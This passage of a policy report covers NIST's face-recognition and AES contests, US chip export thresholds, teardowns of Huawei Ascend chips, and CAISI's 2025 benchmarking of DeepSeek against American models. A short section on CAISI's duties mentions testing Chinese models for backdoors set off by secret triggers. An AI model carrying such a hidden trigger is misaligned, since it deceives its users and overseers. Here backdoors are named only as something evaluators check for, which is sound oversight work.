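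Yitu Technology (2017) called the tests "the official guideline for U.S. government purchases" in a press release, but NIST's reports state that naming a product doesn't mean recommending it. A high rank didn't entitle a company to a contract or protect it from sanctions. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Yitu and Megvii over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. NIST ranked algorithms but didn't combine the rankings into a score for each country, and there is little sign that officials used the results to compare China's AI industry with America's.

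The tests also contained errors. In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots in a companion test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, with a set that had far fewer photographs labeled with the wrong identity. NIST (2019) acknowledged that error rates on the new set were substantially lower than those in earlier reports, so some of the failures it had previously attributed to companies' products were probably mistakes in its own labels.

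### Choosing a cipher

NIST's best-known contest produced a standard cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key, that almost everyone with a phone or computer now uses. The government's old cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, had a key of only 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key by trial and error in 56 hours.

Few people were ready to trust a government replacement for the old cipher. In 1993 the government had promoted SKIPJACK, a secret cipher in a chip that let officials with a court order decrypt messages. Academics objected that they couldn't examine it, and American companies feared that foreigners wouldn't buy it. NIST couldn't force anyone to use its standards, and even federal agencies had been slow to adopt the old cipher. Smid (2021), who led the project, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that NIST's cryptography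 group was small, had usually relied on the National Security Agency to judge the strength of ciphers, and had no money to pay outside researchers.

In January 1997 NIST announced that it would develop an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in public. It discussed the requirements at an open workshop in April and issued the final call in September. Anyone in the world could submit a design or try to break one. The winning design had to be free for everyone to use. The only rewards NIST could offer were prestige for the designers and a good paper topic for people who attacked the designs.

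NIST received fifteen complete designs from 12 countries. When the designers presented them in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience proposed attacks, and by March 1999 researchers had claimed attacks on five of the designs. NIST chose five finalists in August 1999 and asked for more criticism. The critics did much of the work that NIST's own staff couldn't have done. Many had their own designs in the contest, which gave them a strong reason to look for flaws in the others.

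Security mattered most, but nobody found a serious weakness in any finalist, so speed and memory became important. A cipher has to run on bank cards as well as servers. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, describe tests on a smart card with an 8-bit processor and one kilobyte of working memory. Rijndael, a design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, was the best on every measure. Another researcher simulated the ciphers on the Motorola 6805, a still weaker chip, and generally limited them to 120 bytes of working memory. Rijndael was at least twice as fast as any other finalist in that comparison. However, the comparison used an early version of IBM's design, MARS, and took the figures for another finalist, Twofish, from its own designers.

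A thief can sometimes work out a card's key by measuring how much power the card uses. When researchers in another study added a defense against this, MARS and the American design RC6 ran nearly eight times slower, and Rijndael was nearly three times as fast as its closest competitor. MARS and RC6 did well on ordinary desktop processors, so a contest confined to desktops would have been much closer. Of all NIST's tests, this is the best precedent for running AI models on the chips a country has.

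NIST considered giving each finalist a numerical score but decided against it. People disagreed about how much weight to give speed, memory and security, and any formula would have made a debatable judgment look exact. NIST instead published the evidence and explained its choice.

Some people in Europe expected NIST to choose IBM's MARS because IBM was American and had worked with NIST on the old cipher. At a panel in April 2000, representatives of the four other finalists each named Rijndael as the rival they would choose, provided that it got more rounds of scrambling. NIST chose Rijndael that October and did not change the number of rounds.

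NIST published the finished standard in December 2001, and the first implementation passed NIST's checks within four months. By 2021, NIST had validated more than 5,770 implementations. AES became the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi, and the National Security Agency approved it for classified information. NIST later used similar contests for other kinds of cryptography, including one that drew 69 candidates designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

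### What made people trust the results

In all three fields, NIST settled the rules before it saw the results, which made it hard to change a rule to favor a particular product. For the 2018 face recognition test, it published a draft plan for comment in October 2017 and received the first software in January 2018. CAISI took a similar precaution by committing to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's V4.

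Face recognition tests needed secret data, because a company with the photographs could have tuned its software to them. In 2026 NIST opened a platform that also uses sequestered data to test AI. For ciphers, NIST instead published the designs and let people attack them for years, because a good cipher has to survive attackers who know exactly how it works. Neither method let contestants evaluate their own entries.

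Because entry was open, NIST's competitions could produce embarrassing results, such as a foreign winner. Smid writes that a foreign winner would "lend credence to the fairness of the process", and the victory of Rijndael, a foreign entry, was convincing partly because NIST belonged to the department that promotes American business. NIST's AI unit now has a duty to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. It would therefore be easy to believe the unit if it found that China leads in something, but a finding that America leads needs more evidence that outsiders can check.

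Repeated rounds gave developers who did poorly a reason to enter again. Between February and June 2018, some face recognition developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five. In the continuing tests, developers could submit new software only once every four months, as NIST (2021) states for its search test. This limit makes it harder for them to learn about the hidden photographs by trial and error.

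NIST also published its uncertainty, bugs and labeling mistakes along with the scores. Admitting the mistakes was somewhat embarrassing, but a tester that never reports any probably isn't looking hard for them.

### Does this work for frontier AI?

Some AI tests resemble NIST's earlier ones. A hidden software task with an automatic check is quite similar to a hidden photograph with a known identity. But people also use AI models to plan projects, do research and give advice, and these uses have no equivalent of the accurate transcript needed to calculate a word error rate. The AES contest suggests that a standards body can still reach a respected judgment by publishing many kinds of evidence. It also suggests caution about single figures, such as the number of months by which one country trails another, because someone has to decide how much each kind of task counts.

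Speed is a bigger problem. Software for the second phase of the 2018 face test reached NIST in June, and the full report came out in late November. By then, developers had sent in 90 newer algorithms. AES took almost five years, which was reasonable for a cipher that NIST hoped would last for decades, but an AI model may have a successor within months. The better precedent is NIST's continuing test of software that judges whether two photographs match, which has accepted new entries since 2017 and has posted results within a few weeks.

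Cryptographers, who could examine every design in full, also gave NIST a great deal of free expertise. AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, and the people who best know how to get good results from a model usually work for its developer. NIST faced a smaller version of this problem with AES, when some researchers spent around 1,000 hours of computing just to speed up one part of one cipher. NIST left such results out of its main comparisons because the other designs hadn't received the same effort. A tester who runs every AI model in the same scaffold makes a similar choice, which may be part of why CAISI scored V4 lower on software repairs than DeepSeek did.

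The last difficulty is getting the models. A face recognition company could give NIST a file that ran on an ordinary server, but developers keep closed AI models to themselves. Yitu entered partly because a good rank helped it sell its products, whereas a Chinese AI company has little hope of selling to American agencies and may not want to give them a careful measurement of its best work. Grother and colleagues noted that several companies claiming to do face recognition never entered, so their report couldn't show what those companies could do.

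Open-weight models are easier for NIST to test than face recognition software was, because the developer doesn't have to enter them. But NIST can test Chinese models this way only as long as the companies keep publishing them, and only the ones they choose to publish.

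## 2022 to early 2026: chip export limits and the examination of Chinese AI chips

Testing a Chinese chip requires obtaining one, unlike an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has mostly worked on deciding which American chips China may have, rather than on testing Chinese ones. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on a performance figure from the specification sheet, then had to change the limit when the products changed, much as it had with supercomputers in the 1990s.

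### The first limit, and the chips Nvidia made to pass it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. The bureau argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens.

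The rule covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, which the exporter calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is roughly the same for both. A chip reached 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

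The second threshold was a communication speed of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting traffic to the chip's working memory. This speed matters mainly for training, which spreads the work over thousands of chips.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly reached both thresholds for restriction, with an arithmetic score of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations a second) and a communication speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month after the rule came out, Chinese sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) included the company's confirmation that the chip complied with the rule. Nvidia had cut the communication speed to 400 gigabytes a second without changing the arithmetic speed. It then made the H800 by roughly halving the communication speed of its newer H100, according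 to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800. Its arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could legally sell it to them because its communication speed was below the threshold.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

A year later BIS closed this gap. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that some chips outside the first rule had turned out to offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the communication threshold, so slowing the links no longer helped. Companies had also complained that they could calculate the old arithmetic score in several ways, and BIS replaced it with a more carefully defined one, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

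TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could in theory do each second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The speed on a specification sheet already includes that doubling, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters leave out the extra speed that some manufacturers claim for sparse data, where the chip can skip the zeros.

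The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main limit stayed at 4,800.

A limit on each chip invites buyers to get the same power from a larger number of small chips. To prevent this, BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's processing silicon. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) The H100 has 814 square millimeters, for a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia had cut the design into quarters and sold them separately, each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, safely under 4,800, but the same density of 19.4. The rule catches such a chip:

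| Control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia would have had to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, and the buyer would then have had to connect ten times as many chips. This partly addresses GAO's old complaint that computer limits ignored clusters.

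For data-center chips under the lighter control, a company could notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence. BIS exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, including most gaming graphics cards. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

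The new rule barred both the A800 and the H800, so Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* describes it as the company's new flagship for China. The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off, which brings its density down to about 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the last row of the table. A chip designer can meet a density limit this way if it can afford to waste the silicon, as Nvidia could.

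### What the formula leaves out

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it can be the better chip for answering questions. That work also depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and TPP doesn't measure it.

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on either an H100 or an H20. To generate one token, the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes and do about 60 billion operations. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 56 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to 67 tokens. Arithmetic speed barely matters here, since the H100 could do the operations for about 16,500 tokens a second and the H20 for about 2,500.

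A chip serving several users can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each user, so its total output rises with more users until it reaches its arithmetic limit. The H20 reaches that limit, about 2,500 tokens a second, with 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 users and keeps getting faster until it has nearly 300. These figures leave out the memory traffic for each user's earlier text, and including it would favor the H20. Training processes huge batches of text at once, so arithmetic usually limits its speed, and the H100 could be more than six times as fast as the H20.

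BIS designed its 2023 limits with training in mind, and TPP is a reasonable measure for training. TPP became less adequate as developers built models that reason at length before they answer, which takes a lot of inference. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or communication bandwidth. By July the government had assured the company that it would grant the licences.

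Like Adjusted Peak Performance, the formula for supercomputers, TPP is only a theoretical peak, which BIS takes from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

### Selling the H200, with a test on the way out

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD its MI325X, with 25% going to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

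The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. So BIS finally added memory to the measure. The manufacturers' specifications show where the new limits fall:

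| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS probably chose that number to sit just above the two products the president had named, rather than by studying what China could do with the chips. Officials in the 1990s could at least argue about the Stanford method, which used a floor and a ceiling.

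The rule also limits China's purchases of a product to half of what American customers have received, measured in total TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send China up to 500,000. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, confirm that the chips aren't for military users, and list the customers in China and several other countries who will use them remotely.

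Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to test it in the United States. The exporter picks the laboratory, pays it and gives BIS its name and address. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and it can't be under Chinese control or have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. NIST has no part in the process, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

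The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment and must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, communication bandwidth and amount of packaged memory are no higher than the licence application states. This guards against an exporter sending better chips than it declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the rule that the tests verify "performance and security", but all four figures concern performance. The tests don't involve running an AI model, and they would not show the department what a Chinese company could achieve with the chips. Testing in the United States may also have a fiscal purpose, because chips made in Taiwan then have to pass through American customs on their way to China, and the government can collect its share at that point.

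The laboratories can't have had much work for months. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was responsible for part of the delay. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

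The US approved far more chips for export than were delivered. In November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export control law to publish the licence records, which are normally confidential, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries were to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licences.

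The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) says the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they show the most China could have received under those licences. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, BIS may have had less time to check the exporters' claims about supply and customers, which cannot be tested in a laboratory.

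### Is it legal to examine a Huawei chip?

Huawei's Ascend series is China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies worldwide that using Ascend chips could break American law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use, store or service a product if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it.

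BIS reasoned that Huawei or its suppliers had probably designed the chips with American software, or made them on equipment that depends on American technology, without the necessary licences. It therefore presumed a violation for the three listed chips. The penalties can include prison.

The guidance has one exception, which matters to anyone who wants to measure Chinese hardware. BIS won't take action against people who obtain such a chip solely to find out its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. The exception refers to "an individual IC" (integrated circuit), meaning a single chip. It clearly protects a laboratory that cuts one open or times its arithmetic. It's less clear that it protects someone who connects several dozen chips and runs a large model on them for a month, and a cautious lawyer would probably want BIS's written permission first.

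### Who made Huawei's chips?

The best public evidence about Chinese chips comes from TechInsights, a Canadian company that buys electronics and takes them apart. Its engineers open the chip's package, photograph the circuits under microscopes and compare details such as transistor spacing with samples from known factories. They can often identify the manufacturer this way, whatever name is on the package.

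In September 2023 TechInsights opened a new Huawei phone, the Mate 60 Pro, and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the main processor with a 7-nanometer process. The Taiwanese company TSMC had been selling that generation of technology since 2018. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company. The discovery of the SMIC processor embarrassed the US government, because the October 2022 rule had also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Congress that month that the government had no evidence China could make 7-nanometer chips at scale.

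Her point was fair but limited. As with Belenko's MiG-25, a single specimen couldn't show how many more the factory could make. Phone processors are also much smaller than AI chips. A factory with many defects can still get plenty of good small chips from a silicon wafer, but a large chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it.

TechInsights helped to reveal that TSMC had made the silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American sanctions, and TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. The next chip, the 910C, combines two dies (pieces of processing silicon) in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported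 that TSMC had made these dies too, and that several samples contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips’* identifies those parts as HBM2E, an older type of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Huawei designed the 910C, China's leading AI chip, but the samples relied on Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, probably from a stockpile. TSMC replied that the die matched one analyzed in October 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, adds that the Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls. It also cites analysts who think Huawei collected nearly three million TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, before TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. At two dies per chip,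 that would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.

China may still be able to make these dies itself. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei also produces the 910C at SMIC, and a few samples can't show what share comes from there. But because some 910Cs contain TSMC dies, a model's performance on a 910C may partly reflect Taiwanese manufacturing. That makes it poor evidence of what China's domestic ecosystem can do, meaning the chips, memory, factories, software and engineers China can supply without foreign help.

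Six days after the Bloomberg report, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars Chinese organizations and individuals from doing business with the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* mentions that the company still took apart a Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max later and found a processor made with N+3, a newer SMIC process. AI chips are harder to obtain than phones, which anyone can buy in a shop and carry out of China, because the chips mostly go to large customers who have reason to be careful about whom they resell to.

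### How many, and how good?

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of three or more, partly because people count different things. Kessler gave the main official figure to Congress in June 2025:

| Date of estimate | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips in 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg, via Particle News | About 300,000 | 910Cs in 2025, implied by a plan to double output |
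| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg, via Particle News | About 600,000 | 910Cs planned for 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg, via Particle News | Up to 1.6 million | Ascend dies planned for 2026 |
| After the October 2025 teardown | Notebookcheck | 653,000 | 910Cs, an unofficial estimate |

At two dies per chip, the figure of 1.6 million would make at most 800,000 910Cs, which is closer to the other estimates than it first appears. Kessler's number is harder to reconcile with the rest. He may have counted only what Chinese factories could produce and left out chips assembled from the TSMC stockpile, in which case the higher estimates could also be right. All of these figures are estimates or plans, and Huawei has good reason to exaggerate its plans to customers and to hide its supply problems from Washington.

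Memory may limit Huawei more than processing silicon does. Notebookcheck expects high-bandwidth memory to be the bottleneck, and even a large stock of TSMC dies is of little use for AI without it.

TPP allows a rough comparison of chip quality. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 79% of the H200's and 35% of the B200's. It also estimated that the chip reads 3,200 gigabytes a second from memory. The American lead in TPP therefore looks modest or large depending on which Nvidia chip is compared, and the January rule lets China apply for the H200 but not the B200.

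Since the 910C samples had foreign dies and memory, Huawei's next chip is a better guide to domestic production. In September 2025 the company announced the Ascend 950PR for early 2026, with memory of its own design. It promised a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 8,000, and a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, both well below the 910C's figures. Huawei intended this version for the early stage of inference, when the model processes the user's text and arithmetic matters more than bandwidth, so it may have chosen cheaper memory for that reason. Even so, the lower TPP suggests that replacing foreign parts reduced performance somewhat.

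## 2023 to 2025: from the AI Safety Institute to the first DeepSeek report

While BIS was revising its limits on chip exports, NIST's AI unit was testing American models for safety risks. The unit didn't publish a comparison of Chinese and American models until September 2025.

### Testing for danger

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, partly to carry out the department's duties under his executive order on AI. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put Paul Christiano in charge of testing the most advanced models for "capabilities of national security concern" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had led a safety research team at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human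 interests.

AISI couldn't require companies to share their models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let it examine their major new models before and after release. It then ran joint tests with Britain's AI Safety Institute, first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The two institutes tested the models' skill at biology, hacking and software development. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison.

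In November 2024, AISI began to chair an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The group included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies knew far more than NIST about weapons, power grids and pathogens.

In this work, a high score indicated a risk, because a model that solves hacking challenges might help a criminal break into a network. Less than a year later, the same unit published Cybench scores as evidence of an American lead.

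### The week DeepSeek became famous

On 20 January 2025 President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. On the same day DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on computing to train V3, the model it built R1 on, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

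According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, NASA and the Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". It alleged that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, that the model covertly censors information, and that the company built the model with stolen American technology. Benchmarks can test for censorship, but they can't show where an app sends data or how a company got its technology.

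Meanwhile AISI looked likely to shrink or close. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and news reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recent hires. AISI had many recent hires because it was little more than a year old.

In April the House science committee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Tim Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan research organization, told the committee that comparisons with Sputnik were misleading. Fist estimated that V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training around eight months earlier. DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia's chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built Sputnik with its own technology.

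Fist considered V3's low cost less surprising than it looked. V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models from eight months earlier, but across the industry the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold each year, or about 2.5-fold in eight months. If DeepSeek's figure was right, the company had therefore beaten the trend by a factor of about four, which is impressive but much less than the tenfold difference in cost.

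What worried Fist more was that Washington had been surprised at all. DeepSeek had published its research, yet officials had to rely on the company's own account of what its models could do. Fist proposed a permanent government team to

- predict the capabilities of models that rivals hadn't yet released,
- interpret the specifications of foreign chips,
- combine information from intelligence agencies and American AI companies,
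- forecast the consequences for national security, especially in hacking and biology, and
- advise on technical decisions such as which chip properties to use in export controls.

The team would need people who had worked on the largest models, most of whom were in their twenties and outside government. Fist suggested putting it at NIST because the agency could hire flexibly, paid fairly well by government standards and had technical credibility. The commerce secretary could give the job to AISI.

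### Two sets of instructions

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its agreements with companies and its work on dangerous capabilities, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also gained the duty to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The new duty covered part of what Fist had proposed but left out foreign chips and rivals' unreleased models.

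Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. It gave CAISI four main duties in testing models:

- With AI developers and expert agencies, evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks.
- With national security agencies, assess the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' AI in the American economy, including possible backdoors (hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off). These assessments were to cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of the competition.
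- Study frontier models from China for agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and for censorship, and publish the evaluations "as appropriate".
- With those agencies and research institutions, build national security tests and keep them up to date.

NIST's September announcement of the first results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes the third duty more broadly than the plan does, as publishing evaluations of frontier models from China. The plan requires CAISI to publish only its findings on censorship and party talking points. CAISI also had to compare capabilities, but the plan didn't require it to publish those results.

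### Capability: a large lead in hacking, a small one in knowledge

CAISI released the evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models: R1; its May update, R1-0528; and V3.1, which had come out in August. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

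NIST's announcement said that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. When CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December, it listed scores for most of these models on eight benchmarks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
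| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
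| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

NIST's announcement said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 on software and hacking. This is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 led by 12 points, so it solved 22% more tasks. On each of the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved more than 80% more tasks. On general knowledge, the lead was about one point.

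CAISI's choice of software and settings can lower a model's score, as it did with V4 the following spring, but it does not seem to have held back DeepSeek in particular in this evaluation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, all three developers had reported higher scores than CAISI measured. The gap was largest for GPT-5, at 12 points below OpenAI's reported 74.9%. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 11 points below its reported 66%, and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored about six points below its reported figure.

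The choice of models matters more. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open-weight models, including some with the safety training removed, and complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Meta's Llama. CAISI did include one, gpt-oss, but V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table, losing only on hacking. A company looking for a model to run on its own servers could reasonably have concluded from these scores that the Chinese model was better.

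V3.1 also outscored Opus 4 on science and on both mathematics tests. The claim that the best American model won on nearly every benchmark is true mostly because of GPT-5, which had been out for less than two months.

Hartford also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks, which nobody outside the center can reproduce. The complaint is fair for any finding that rests on those tests alone, but well-known public tests also support the main findings on capability.

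In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute that favors tight export controls, focused more on DeepSeek's progress. From R1 in January to V3.1 in August, DeepSeek's score rose from 25% to 55% on software repair and from 17% to 40% on Cybench. Burnham concluded that the existing chip controls were insufficient. The scores alone can't establish that, because they don't show how fast DeepSeek would have improved with unlimited chips.

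### Cost: which American model?

DeepSeek was known for its low prices, so the cost finding was the most surprising. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

AI companies charge by the token, but a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same task. A buyer wants to know the cost per solved task, which is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. CAISI chose two models that performed similarly and compared how much each cost to run on whole tasks. If both solve about the same number, the ratio of their total bills is roughly the ratio of their costs per solved task.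 Liz Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the bills included retries and the use of tools.

The companies' list prices help to explain the result. In September 2025 DeepSeek charged less than OpenAI did for GPT-5-mini when the model wrote text, but over twice as much when it read. Agents read far more than they write. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 3 million old ones, for which both companies gave a large discount:

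| Price per million tokens | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek after its late-September price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | $2.00 | $1.68 | $0.42 |
| Read for the first time | $0.25 | $0.56 | $0.28 |
| Reread | $0.025 | $0.07 | $0.028 |
| Cost of the example task | $0.28 | $0.52 | $0.22 |

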